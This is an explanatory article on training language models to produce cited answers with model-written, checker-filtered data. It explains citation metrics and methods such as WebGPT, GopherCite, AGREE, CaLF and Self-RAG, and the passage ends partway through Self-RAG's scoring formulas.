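# Training language models to cite their sources with model-written data

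## What is a cited answer, and why train on ones written by models?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. Its developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it for particular uses, such as answering questions. It writes as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right, so a reader who sees only the answer cannot easily tell whether it is correct. One remedy is to give the model source texts along with the question and have it mark which source each sentence is based on. This is called a cited answer, and the reader can check it by opening the sources.

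Researchers can train a model to write this way by fine-tuning it on many good cited answers. People can write these examples, but this is slow and expensive. Since about 2022, research groups have had language models write many of them, usually with a second program to discard answers that their sources don't support. That program also makes mistakes, so unsupported answers can end up in the training data.

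### The task

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) gave the task a form that much later work has kept, and introduced ALCE, a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring method) for cited question answering. The input is a question and a large collection of 100-word passages. A search program, the retriever, picks out the passages that look most relevant, and the model receives the question with the top few, typically three to five for the models of that year. The model answers in sentences, each with up to three markers that point to passages. Commercial products of the time, such as Bing Chat, cited whole web pages. Gao and colleagues preferred short passages because a person can check one quickly and because more of them fit into the limited text a model could take in at once.

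Suppose the question is when the United States broke away from England, and the model receives three passages. Passage 1 gives the date of the Declaration of Independence, passage 2 discusses decolonization in general terms, and passage 3 covers the Treaty of Paris. The model might write:

> The American colonies declared independence in July 1776 [1]. Britain recognised their independence in the Treaty of Paris, signed in September 1783 [2][3]. France had already recognised the new country in 1778 [2].

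### How citations are scored

Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that are fully supported by the passages they cite. For each sentence, the scorer joins all the cited passages into a single text and checks whether that text supports the whole sentence. The sentence gets 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A sentence with no citation gets 0.

citation recall = (sentences that their cited passages fully support) ÷ (all sentences)

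Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that contribute to supporting their sentence.

citation precision = (citations that contribute to support) ÷ (all citations)

A citation contributes if its sentence scores 1 for recall and the citation is not irrelevant. Gao and colleagues call a citation irrelevant when its passage alone does not support the sentence but the sentence's other cited passages together do. If φ(text, sentence) is 1 when the text supports the sentence and 0 otherwise, then citation c of sentence s is irrelevant when φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages that s cites, s) = 1.

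ALCE reports the two numbers side by side. Later studies often add citation F1, their harmonic mean, as Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) did in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*:

citation F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two values, so a model cannot hide poor precision behind good recall.

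In the example, passage 1 supports the first sentence and passage 3 supports the second, but passage 2 does not support the third. Two of the three sentences are supported, so recall is 2/3. Of the four citations, only passage 1 in the first sentence and passage 3 in the second count, so precision is 2/4, or 1/2. Passage 2 is irrelevant in the second sentence, and the last citation fails because its sentence is unsupported. F1 is 2 × 1/2 × 2/3 ÷ (1/2 + 2/3) = 4/7, about 0.57.

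The third sentence is true, since France did recognise the United States in 1778, but it scores 0 because the metric measures only whether the cited text supports the sentence. A sentence with two facts also gets no credit if the passages support only one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a quirk in precision. If two passages each support half of a sentence, both count, because removing either leaves the sentence without full support. But if the sentence also cites a third passage that supports all of it, the two half-supporting passages score 0, although a reader might find them useful.

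All of this depends on a way to decide whether a text supports a sentence. Gao and colleagues paid annotators to do this for a sample. For thousands of answers, researchers use an entailment checker, a model trained for natural language inference (NLI). The model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "the treaty was signed in September 1783" entails that the treaty dates from 1783, contradicts a date of 1784 and leaves open who signed. To check citations, researchers join the passages to form the premise, use the sentence as the hypothesis and count only entailment as support.

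The checker most relevant to the work described here is called TRUE, after *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a study that compared 12 automatic ways of detecting when a text departs from its source. Checkers based on entailment were among the best. For that comparison, the team fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, on a collection called Adversarial NLI. ALCE uses a version of the same size trained on different data, made up of six collections of labelled sentence pairs, some of them from fact-checking. It outputs "1" if the premise entails the hypothesis. ALCE's scoring with this checker agreed with human judgements of whether a sentence's citations support it 85.1% of the time.

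*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) uses these metrics as ALCE defined them, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that are not plain text.

### Answer correctness and the test sets

An answer can have good citations and still be a poor answer. Gao and colleagues showed this by testing two deliberate cheats on one of their question sets. Copying the top retrieved passage as the answer and citing it gave a citation recall of 99.4%, and copying only its first two sentences gave 98.7%, compared with 73.6% for answers written by ChatGPT. But the two copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, against 40.4% for ChatGPT, and the whole passage scored badly on a separate measure of fluency. Studies of citation therefore also measure whether answers are correct, and each test set does this in its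 own way.

| Test set | Questions | How studies score answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous factual questions with several valid short answers | Share of the known short answers that appear word for word in the text |
| QAMPARI | Factual questions with a list as the answer, such as the films of one actor; 13 items on average | Match with the known list; five correct items count as full recall |
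| ELI5 | How, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | Share of three key claims, drawn by a model from the human answer, that the TRUE checker finds in the text |
| StrategyQA | Questions that need a search for facts and unstated steps of reasoning | Accuracy of the yes or no that opens the answer |

The first three make up ALCE, with 1,000 questions each. Some training studies add StrategyQA, including *Advancing Large Language Model Attribution through Self-Improving* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a method called START. Scores on different test sets are not comparable. With the same prompt and the same number of passages, ChatGPT's citation recall in 2023 was 73.6% on ASQA, 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI, where every item in the list counts as a sentence and needs its own support.

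### How training works

In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model that already writes fluent text and train it further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. Here the input is a question q with its passages D, and the output is a cited answer y. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the desired answers more probable. It does so by reducing

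loss = − Σ log P(y | q, D; θ)

where the sum runs over all the examples. Nothing in this formula refers to truth or support. A wrong citation in the training set therefore pulls the model towards wrong citations as effectively as a right one pulls it towards right ones, and for this reason so much of the effort goes into the quality of the examples.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on outputs that a stronger model wrote. The smaller model learns to imitate the larger one on a particular task, without access to the larger model's parameters.

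Rejection sampling means generating several answers to the same question, scoring each one and keeping the best. Doing this each time a user asks something improves the answers without changing the model, but it multiplies the compute needed for each. A system can also do it in advance and train on the best answers. Gao and colleagues tried rejection sampling without training. They had ChatGPT write four answers per question and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. On ASQA, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%. When people graded a sample of the same kinds of answers, they found about half the improvement that the automatic scoring showed.

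Preference optimization uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and trains the model to favour the better one. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage:

r(y) = β × log [ P(y) under the model in training ÷ P(y) under the frozen copy ]

loss = − log σ( r(better answer) − r(worse answer) )

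The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move away from the copy. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better answer, relative to the copy, by more than that of the worse one. In their work on START, Huang and colleagues argued that such pairs are useful because fine-tuning on good answers alone mostly teaches the form of citation, such as where to put the markers, while the model can learn what goes wrong from flawed answers.

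### WebGPT and GopherCite

The first large systems to cite sources relied heavily on human work. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model issued commands to search, follow links and quote from pages, then wrote an answer from the quotes it had collected. GPT-3 had not been trained on the format of these commands, so the team first recorded people using the same browser to answer questions. They collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, and then 21,548 comparisons in which a person read two model-written answers with their references and chose the better one.

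A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10. At those rates, the data took roughly 5,100 hours to collect, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The work also required skilled people. Most of the 56 contractors held university degrees, and the five most productive supplied about half the data. When two contractors compared the same pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time.

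Collecting more demonstrations would have helped little. Nakano and colleagues estimated that doubling their number raised the model's score by about 0.13 points. On their scale, a one-point lead means that people prefer an answer 73% of the time, so a 0.13-point lead means they prefer it about 53% of the time. The comparisons improved quality more. The team used them to train a reward model, which predicts the answer a person would prefer, and then used the reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time.

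DeepMind trained GopherCite without collecting human demonstrations, which *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) calls "standard, but expensive". Instead, the team showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers, each with a quotation from a web page as evidence. Contractors judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it. The team fine-tuned Gopher on about 5,000 answers that passed and trained a reward model on a further 33,242 rated pairs. They had also tried a cheaper method, using a template to turn an existing set of human-marked questions and evidence into cited answers, but it produced poor models whose answers varied little.

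GopherCite's performance depended heavily on the human ratings used to train its reward model. On a filtered set of factual questions, raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported when the reward model chose the best of 64 attempts. A single attempt by the same fine-tuned model reached about 50%. The test covered only 115 questions, so each figure is uncertain by six to eight points, far less than the gap of about 30 points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the system was no more truthful than before. A quotation can fully support a false claim, so Menick and colleagues treated citation as only one part of making models trustworthy.

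In GopherCite, the model already wrote the training answers, and people only sorted them. AGREE, a 2023 method, used an entailment checker instead of people to do the sorting.

### The steps that the pipelines share

Few groups outside the large companies could have paid for data on that scale, and there was little existing data they could use. OpenAI released WebGPT's comparisons, but Gao and colleagues still described the training data behind both systems as closed, and they found no examples with citations for ALCE's own question sets. In one experiment, they trained a small model on more than 4,000 ASQA answers without citations, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence it wrote. Its citation recall was 58.1%, well below ChatGPT's. Prompting small open models also worked poorly. Meta's LLaMA-13B, released in 2023, reached a citation recall of 10.6% on ASQA when given passages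 and instructions. It could copy facts from the passages but cited the wrong passages or none.

Later pipelines have much in common with one another. Huang and colleagues, for example, built one to train a system called FRONT. They took real Google queries from an existing dataset and retrieved the top 100 documents for each from a cleaned copy of the web. A second model reordered the documents and kept the best five, and ChatGPT used these to write an answer with citations. The team dropped answers that ChatGPT labelled uninformative. They then used a classifier to score how well the cited documents supported each statement, and removed answers whose average score fell below a threshold. This left nearly 8,000 answers for training.

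Other pipelines change the order or combine steps. In START, the model first answers from memory, without sources or citations. It then splits its answer into single claims, writes artificial documents that contain those claims, and adds the citations last. Each claim's source is already known by then, because the model wrote the document to contain it.

The pipelines differ most in who writes the answers. In WebGPT, people write them, which costs the most per example. In FRONT, a stronger model writes them, which is cheaper but still means paying for that model, and the student picks up the teacher's habits. A model can also write its own training answers, without people or a stronger model. But a model that cites badly writes few answers worth keeping, so few pass the filter in the early rounds.

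The last two cases still depend on human labour. The classifier that filtered FRONT's data was trained on human judgements of search engines' citations. START scores its own answers with the TRUE checker, which was trained partly on fact-checking datasets for which annotators wrote claims and compared them with evidence from Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues describe START as needing no human annotation. That is accurate for the cited answers, but people supplied many of the labels used to train the checker.

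## How does a checker turn a model's own answers into training data?

In AGREE (Adaptation for GRounding EnhancEment), a language model answers questions, a checker adds citations and picks the best-supported answer, and the model then trains on the result. Grounding here means that sources support what the answer says. Ye, Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Texas at Austin developed the method in *Effective Large Language Model Adaptation for Improved Grounding and Citation Generation* (2023). It needs only a list of questions, a collection of texts to search and an entailment checker, without human-written answers or a stronger model.

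### From a question to a training example

The team took 4,500 questions from three existing datasets and ignored their reference answers. They took 2,500 from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of real search queries, 1,000 from StrategyQA, and 1,000 from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For each question, a retriever found five passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The team gave the model the question and passages and told it to answer in three to five sentences. The model wrote four different answers to each question, all without citations. The instruction contained no worked examples, partly because examples might have biased the answers and partly because the tuned model would later answer new questions without any.

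The TRUE checker then works through each answer sentence by sentence. If φ(d, s) is the checker's score, from 0 to 1, for how well passage d supports sentence s, then sentence sᵢ gets its citation Eᵢ by this rule:

eᵢ = the passage, out of the five, with the highest φ(eᵢ, sᵢ)

Eᵢ = {eᵢ} if φ(eᵢ, sᵢ) > 0.7, and otherwise no citation

If no passage scores above 0.5, the checker's usual threshold for entailment, the sentence goes on a list of unsupported statements. Ye and colleagues set a higher threshold of 0.7 for citations to make them more precise. A sentence whose best passage scores between 0.5 and 0.7 gets no citation and doesn't go on the list.

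The grounding score of an answer with n sentences is the average support that its citations provide, and the answer with the highest score becomes the training example A*:

G = (1/n) × Σ φ(Eᵢ, sᵢ)

A* = the answer, out of the four, with the highest G

If the sentences of one answer have best scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30, the third gets no citation and counts as zero, so G = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.60. Another answer with scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75 gets G = 0.78, so it goes into the training set instead. It would be chosen even if only the first answer were correct, because G measures support and the team used no reference answers.

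Choosing among the model's own answers also limits how much training changes the model. Ye and colleagues aim to find answers that are as probable as possible under the original model while keeping G above a threshold. Picking the best of four samples approximates this, since the original model wrote all four. But they set no minimum score in practice, so a question with four poorly supported answers still produces a training example.

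Poorly supported sentences are useful in AGREE because the training text ends with a list of the unsupported statements. One StrategyQA question asks whether Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, could hypothetically see the bald spot on Frankenstein's monster from above. The training answer says yes. It cites one passage for the monster's bald head and another for the height of John Bloom, a 7-foot-4 actor who played the monster. It also correctly gives Wadlow's height as 8 feet 11 inches, but none of the five passages mentions this, so the sentence appears on the list. The opening sentence, which answers the question, has no citation and isn't on the list, as happens when a sentence's best score falls between 0.5 and 0.7.

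The last step is supervised fine-tuning on these texts, with the list as part of the output. Ye and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They applied the method to two 2023 models, Meta's Llama-2-13B and Google's text-bison.

### Why no sentence cites two passages

The rule that assigns citations selects only the best passage for each sentence, so no sentence in the training data has more than one citation. This saves computation, because with five passages the checker scores each sentence five times, whereas trying every combination would take 31 checks.

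Some sentences need two sources. Suppose one passage dates France's recognition of the United States to 1778 and another dates Britain's to 1783. The sentence "France recognised the country five years before Britain" follows from the two passages together but from neither alone. AGREE scores the sentence against each passage separately and lists it as unsupported if both scores are low. The model then learns to label a sound inference as unsupported.

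The rule also affects the citation scores, because an answer with at most one citation per sentence cannot have lower precision than recall. An unsupported citation leaves its sentence unsupported and so lowers both scores, while an uncited sentence lowers only recall. AGREE's precision is higher than its recall on every test set and with both models.

Ye and colleagues note that the checker detects full support better than partial support, so they expect the tuned model to favour passages that support a whole sentence. They suggest collecting human-labelled examples of partial support.

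### Searching again for what is missing

The tuned model lists its own unsupported sentences, so a system can use them to look for better evidence. Ye and colleagues call this test-time adaptation, although the model's parameters don't change.

The model first answers the question from retrieved passages, citing its sources and listing any unsupported sentences. The system keeps the cited passages and searches for more, using the unsupported sentences as queries. If the model lists none, the system searches with the original question again and takes passages that the model hasn't seen. The next input combines the kept and new passages, up to the number that the model can take. The model then writes a new answer from scratch, because Ye and colleagues found that this produced more fluent text than editing the old one. The process stops after four answers.

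One example question is where the world's largest recorded wave occurred. The first search found a passage on the 1958 earthquake and megatsunami in Lituya Bay, Alaska. Tuned text-bison answered that the largest wave had occurred in Lituya Bay, but the passage didn't call it the largest, so that sentence had no citation. A search using the sentence as the query found a passage describing the highest wave ever recorded, 524 metres, in Lituya Bay in 1958, and another on the fall of rock and ice that caused it. The new answer cited the first of these passages for the location and the second for the landslide.

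The unsupported sentence was a better query than the question because it already contained a possible answer. If that answer is wrong, though, the system will look for evidence to support a false claim. Ye and colleagues don't measure how often this happens.

In another example, the question was who played the Weasley brothers in the Harry Potter films. Text-bison first named only James and Oliver Phelps, the twins who played Fred and George. That sentence had support, so the system searched again with the original question, and the next answer added Chris Rankin, who played Percy. It still left out three brothers, including Ron, so an answer can have complete citations and still be incomplete.

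### What AGREE achieved

Ye and colleagues compared the tuned models with the same models given a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows citation recall in percent, and "search" means test-time adaptation.

| Test set | Llama-2-13B, prompted | Tuned | Tuned with search | text-bison, prompted | Tuned | Tuned with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 42.8 | 50.5 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
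| StrategyQA | 20.6 | 25.5 | 30.2 | 13.6 | 33.4 | 39.2 |
| ASQA | 38.2 | 50.2 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |
| QAMPARI | 10.2 | 40.4 | 51.4 | 22.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Enterprise | 30.6 | 50.6 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

Tuning alone improved recall in every case. On ASQA, tuning raised Llama-2-13B's recall by 12 points and search added almost 14 more, while text-bison gained 19 points from tuning and 7 from search. In a later summary, *Effective large language model adaptation for improved grounding*, Ye and Sun (2024) reported that the relative gain over earlier approaches was often more than 30%.

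Answer correctness changed much less. Llama-2-13B's score on ASQA was 35.2% when prompted, 35.7% after tuning and 39.4% with search. The prompted and tuned models read the same passages, so only the search provided new facts to use. On QAMPARI, where answers are long lists, the model's correctness fell from 21.0% to 17.1% after tuning and recovered only to 17.9% with search.

The search also increases the computation needed for each question. A prompted model processed about 2,800 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word) per question, many of them in the worked examples. The tuned model processed only 1,210 for a single answer, but 4,840 for all four. Ye and colleagues did not test a prompted model with the same number of extra searches, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from search depends on tuning.

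In two of the methods tested, the model answers from memory and a program then adds the citations. The first cites the passage that the retriever ranked as most relevant to each sentence, and the second uses the TRUE checker to choose the passage. On ASQA, Llama-2-13B reached a citation recall of 23.6% with the first and 33.6% with the second, both lower than with prompting. A checker can find support only if a passage matches what the model wrote, which is more likely when the model has read the passages first. AGREE has the model read the passages before it answers, both in training and in use.

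The last three test sets in the table were not used in training, though ASQA is still related to the training data because its questions derive from Natural Questions. Enterprise is a harder test because it uses customer-support questions and a private document collection instead of Wikipedia. Tuning still raised Llama-2-13B's citation score there by 20 points, though search didn't help the model. Enterprise had no reference answers, so only the citations were scored.

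Variety in the training questions seems to help. Text-bison trained on NQ questions alone reached 43.7% recall on QAMPARI, compared with 60.1% when trained on the full mixture. But NQ supplied only 2,500 of the mixture's 4,500 questions, so having fewer examples could explain part of the gap.

In another version, the team trained Llama-2-13B on answers that text-bison had written. Recall on ASQA was 58.5%, compared with 50.2% after training on Llama's own answers, and on QAMPARI it was 52.5% compared with 40.4%. On Enterprise it was slightly lower, at 48.1% compared with 50.6%. Text-bison's answers were better supported to begin with, so they gave Llama better examples to imitate. Llama's recall on ASQA still fell short of text-bison's own 65.9%, and its answers there were no more correct than with prompting. Ye and colleagues preferred training on a model's own answers because the terms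 of commercial models may restrict what others can do with their output.

The TRUE checker both chose the training data and scored the results, and Ye and colleagues accept that its limits apply to both.

### CaLF: a different checker and a stricter filter

In *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models*, Aly, Tang and colleagues at Cambridge and Amazon Web Services (2024) used one checker for training and another for scoring. Their method, CaLF, trains with AlignScore, a factual consistency model with 355 million parameters that was built from 15 datasets covering several kinds of task. Factual consistency models are closely related to entailment checkers and judge whether all the facts in a sentence agree with a given text. The scoring checker, TRUE, is about 30 times larger than AlignScore and differs in architecture and training data. Training on labels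 from an imperfect automatic source, as CaLF does, is called weak supervision.

CaLF starts with four examples of good cited answers and 1,000 questions without cited answers. Unlike AGREE, it also uses a list of the facts that each answer should contain. The model reads three passages per question and writes several answers with citations. For more variety, the system also copies the sentences and changes the citations to other passages that the retriever ranked highly. A sentence with the wrong citation may get the right one this way.

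An answer enters the training set only if it passes three tests at once:

citation recall > Θ, and citation precision > Θ, and answer correctness > Θ

CaLF uses AlignScore to judge whether cited passages support a sentence. Recall is computed from all of a sentence's cited passages together, so the training data can include sentences that cite several sources. The threshold Θ starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.1 at a time until at least three answers pass. A weak model can therefore start with very little data, selected by a lower standard.

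CaLF also changes how the model learns from the examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of an answer counts equally towards the loss. Aly and colleagues multiply each token's contribution by a weight wₜ between 0 and 1:

loss = − (1/|y|) × Σ wₜ × log P(yₜ | q, D, earlier tokens)

Here yₜ is token t of the answer y, |y| is the number of tokens, q is the question and D the passages. The weights come from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. The players here are the words of a sentence, and the result is AlignScore's judgement that the source supports it. Within each sentence, the system rescales the values so that the least important word gets 0 and the most important gets 1. In the sentence "In the 1968 film Planet of the Apes, Galen was played by Wright King", the name Wright King gets more weight than "of" or "was". Citation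 markers always get 1 because they aren't part of the checker's input and so have no Shapley value. The weighting is meant to teach the model the facts and citations without changing its general way of writing.

The system then generates and filters again with the tuned model for up to eight rounds, stopping early when the pass rate no longer improves. On ASQA, most of the improvement came within the first three rounds.

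### What CaLF achieved

Aly and colleagues tested three open models with 7 billion parameters each. The table gives their citation F1 in percent with prompting, ordinary fine-tuning on the four starting examples, and CaLF.

| Model | ASQA, prompted | Four examples | CaLF | ELI5, prompted | Four examples | CaLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 49.9 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 38.2 | 48.7 | 66.5 |
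| Mistral-Instruct | 22.3 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 19.5 | 49.9 | 66.0 |
| MistralOrca | 55.6 | 62.6 | 81.5 | 43.3 | 57.7 | 73.1 |

On average, CaLF scored 34.1 points above prompting and 15.5 above fine-tuning on four examples. ChatGPT, with a prompt, scored 73.1% on ASQA and 50.5% on ELI5. All three small models trained with CaLF beat it on ELI5, and two beat it on ASQA. Mistral-Instruct tripled its ASQA score after training on four examples, so its low starting score probably came more from failing to cite than from being unable to match facts to sources.

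To see which parts of the method mattered, the team added them one at a time. On ASQA, the filtered answers raised MistralOrca's citation recall from 57.5% to 75.8%, and the weighted loss raised it to 84.1%. The weighted loss also helped preserve the content of the answers, which Aly and colleagues measured as the share of expected facts that appeared in an answer and had support in the passages. For Mistral-Instruct on ASQA, this share fell from 28.3% to 24.1% with filtered data alone, then rose to 29.6% with the weighted loss. Filtering alone made the model cite better but include less of what the question asked for. Answers also tended to shrink to a single sentence until the team reduced the weight of the token that ends an answer to 0.02.

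MistralOrca did nearly as well on ASQA when CaLF trained it on questions from other datasets. Its citation F1 was 79.5% with ELI5 questions and 80.0% with questions from Hagrid, a set of cited answers written by GPT-4. Fine-tuning the same model instead on the 335 Hagrid answers that people had judged supported and informative gave only 51.3%. CaLF transferred less well to ELI5, where citation F1 was 57.3% with ASQA questions and 54.6% with Hagrid questions, compared with 73.1% with ELI5's own. ELI5 has broader questions and takes its passages from web pages, whereas the other two datasets use Wikipedia.

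Four people, some of them authors, also rated 180 answers from CaLF and from the model trained on four examples. Based on their ratings, CaLF had a citation F1 of 91.5%, compared with 72.7% for the other model. This supports the automatic scores, though the sample was small. But on ELI5, the raters found CaLF's answers less informative, scoring them 3.3 out of 5 compared with 4.1. The ELI5 passages were often barely relevant to the question, but CaLF stayed close to them, so it wrote accurate citations for unhelpful answers.

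Biographies showed the same dependence on the retriever. CaLF's citation recall was 92.7%, but its factual accuracy, measured independently, was 83.4%. Aly and colleagues suspected that the gap came from passages about the wrong person. When the model declined to answer unless a passage title matched the name in the question, accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Training with CaLF took almost 14 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about one hour for training on the four examples alone. The trained model takes no more compute to run than any other fine-tuned model of its size. In a separate test, using TRUE for filtering as well as scoring raised the score by more than TRUE's quality as a checker would explain, which confirmed the reason for using a different checker for each.

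### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Neither AGREE nor CaLF tested what happens when a model trains on its own answers without any selection. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) did, but with computer code instead of citations. A model that trained on its own unfiltered programs did worse than before on two versions of a coding benchmark. Training on programs that had passed the model's own verification improved it. The best results came from both generating more candidates and verifying them more strictly. Code differs from prose in important ways, so this is only indirect evidence that the checker is essential in citation training.

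Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained their own checker because they wanted citations that point to parts of sentences, and an entailment checker doesn't judge whether a citation is too long. If the question is when the Great Barrier Reef became a UNESCO site, the citation should cover the words that give the year, 1981, and the earlier clause that names the reef, but not the rest of either sentence. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 human-labelled examples to score citation quality, and used it to filter examples that other models had written.

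An F1 score from 0 to 1 measured how much the words in a model's citation overlapped with those in the citation people had marked. Training on 500 human-labelled examples alone raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.46 to 0.73. Adding filtered machine-written examples, for a total of 1,000, raised it only to 0.77. Most of the gain therefore came from the human-labelled examples, although the experiment was small.

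Other methods choose citations separately from writing the answer. *SelfCite* (2025) starts from a model that can already cite individual sentences. It samples ten alternative citations for what the model has written, picks the best and also applies preference optimization. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) includes a LoRA adapter for IBM's 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.2 model. The adapter takes a finished answer from any language model and finds the source sentences that support each of its sentences. AGREE used TRUE for a similar task, but only while preparing the training data. The adapter runs each time someone uses the system, and it can return several source sentences for one statement.

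*C²-Cite* (2026) suggests that better data alone is not enough. It produces synthetic data the same way as the earlier SynSciQA datasets but changes how the model handles citations during training, drawing on the context around them. With Llama-3-8B, it beat the earlier system FRONT by an average of 5.8% on citation quality and 17.4% on correctness across three datasets. It also beat models trained on the SynSciQA datasets. CaLF's weighted loss also suggests that the training method matters, since it improved results from the filtered data without changing any examples.

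*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) avoided most of the need for a checker by choosing the source to cite before the model wrote its answer. The questions covered Greek legal, energy, financial and medical documents, with some general text. The pipeline gave a model with 27 billion parameters a question and the one passage known to answer it. It then added two to five misleading passages on similar topics, shuffled them all and put the number of the right passage in the citation. If the model could not answer from the passage, the pipeline made an example that trained the system to decline. These examples contained only misleading passages and made up about a fifth of the 40,000 total.

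An audit of the 30,903 examples with answers found three wrong citations. An automated judge also flagged 20.4% of the examples that taught the model to decline, on the grounds that their passages did contain an answer. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then gave the judge examples from which they had removed the answer, and it still flagged 23.5% of them. Most of the apparent errors were therefore the judge's mistakes, and they estimated the real error rate at about 5%.

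They mixed the examples with general Greek instructions and trained an NVIDIA model on the result. On their own benchmark, the share of its answers that stayed within the supplied passages rose from 25.2% to 84.5%, and the share judged correct rose from 29.4% to 66.9%. The judge was from the same family as the model that wrote the benchmark, which may have raised the share judged correct. The trained model declined only 30.5% of the questions that the passages could not answer, though that was up from 1.2%.

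Every cited answer in the training data cites exactly one passage, which is stricter than AGREE's limit of one passage per sentence. Kirouane and Petrocheilos list this limit as a gap, and 23% of the questions in their benchmark need more than one step of reasoning.

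## How do models learn to judge their own sources with reflection tokens?

AGREE and CaLF use the checker only to prepare the training data. AGREE's finished model lists its unsupported sentences, but only after it completes the answer. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to judge its sources sentence by sentence as it writes, and used the judgements to choose between competing versions of each sentence. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means giving a model retrieved passages along with the question.

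### The four kinds of token

The model gives its judgements as reflection tokens, special symbols that Asai and colleagues added to its vocabulary. It produces them the same way it produces words, by predicting what comes next.

| Token | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether the next sentence needs a source | Yes, no, or continue with the passage already found |
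| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the question | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage supports the sentence | Fully, partially, or no support (which includes contradiction) |
| Usefulness | Whether the whole answer is helpful | 1 to 5 |

The support token works roughly like an entailment checker, with a middle grade for partial support. The usefulness token is designed to rate how helpful and informative an answer looks, regardless of whether it is true, so a fluent false answer can get a 5.

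### Training the critic

Labelling every sentence by hand would have cost too much, so Asai and colleagues had GPT-4 label part of the corpus, with separate instructions and at least one worked example for each kind of token. They collected about 12,600 retrieval labels, 19,300 relevance labels, 11,200 support labels and 3,800 usefulness labels. Using GPT-4 for the whole corpus would have been expensive and hard for others to reproduce, so they trained a critic by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B to predict GPT-4's labels. They also asked GPT-4 to explain its judgements, but trained the critic to predict only the tokens.

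On held-out examples, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels and 93.5% of support labels, but only 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. Many of the usefulness errors were between scores of 4 and 5, which people also disagree about. A smaller critic with 3 billion parameters matched only 73.1% of the support labels.

### Inserting the judgements into a corpus

The training corpus had 145,619 pairs of instructions and answers. About 92,000 came from general instruction collections, which include requests for poems and everyday advice. The rest came from datasets that depend more on facts, including 3,897 examples from ASQA. All the answers already existed, some written by people and others by language models. The new model-written data consists of judgements about these answers.

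The critic first decides whether an answer would benefit from sources. If it wouldn't, the critic adds only a usefulness rating. Otherwise, the retriever searches with the instruction and the answer together, and the critic checks the answer one sentence at a time. For each sentence that needs evidence, it labels the relevance of the retrieved passages and how well each one supports the sentence. The pipeline then inserts one passage before the sentence, with the relevance token between them and the support token after the sentence. For a question about when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, the result contains, in order, a passage giving the premiere date, the label "relevant", the answer "October 23, 2016", the label "fully supported" and a usefulness rating of 5.

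When several relevant passages fully or partially support a sentence, Self-RAG's pipeline takes the one the retriever ranked highest, so it can choose a partially supporting passage over a fully supporting one. When no passage offers any support, the pipeline picks one at random and keeps the sentence with the unfavourable label attached. AGREE and CaLF instead select answers for their support.

Asai and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on this corpus. If x is the instruction, y the answer and r its reflection tokens, the training reduces

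loss = − Σ log P(y, r | x)

The loss leaves out the text of the inserted passages, so the model doesn't learn to write passages. The resulting model, called the generator, produces both text and reflection tokens, so the system no longer needs the critic.

### How the tokens choose a sentence

Before each sentence, the generator assigns probabilities to the values of the retrieval token. The system searches if

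P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)] > δ

The threshold δ was 0.2 for most tasks. For ASQA it was 0, because every answer there needs citations. If the system searches, the generator reads the passages separately and in parallel, usually five of them, and writes one candidate sentence for each. A candidate's score is

score = P(sentence) + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

Each of the last three terms comes from the probabilities of the token's values, scaled so that they add up to 1:

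relevance = P(relevant)

support = P(fully) + 0.5 × P(partially)

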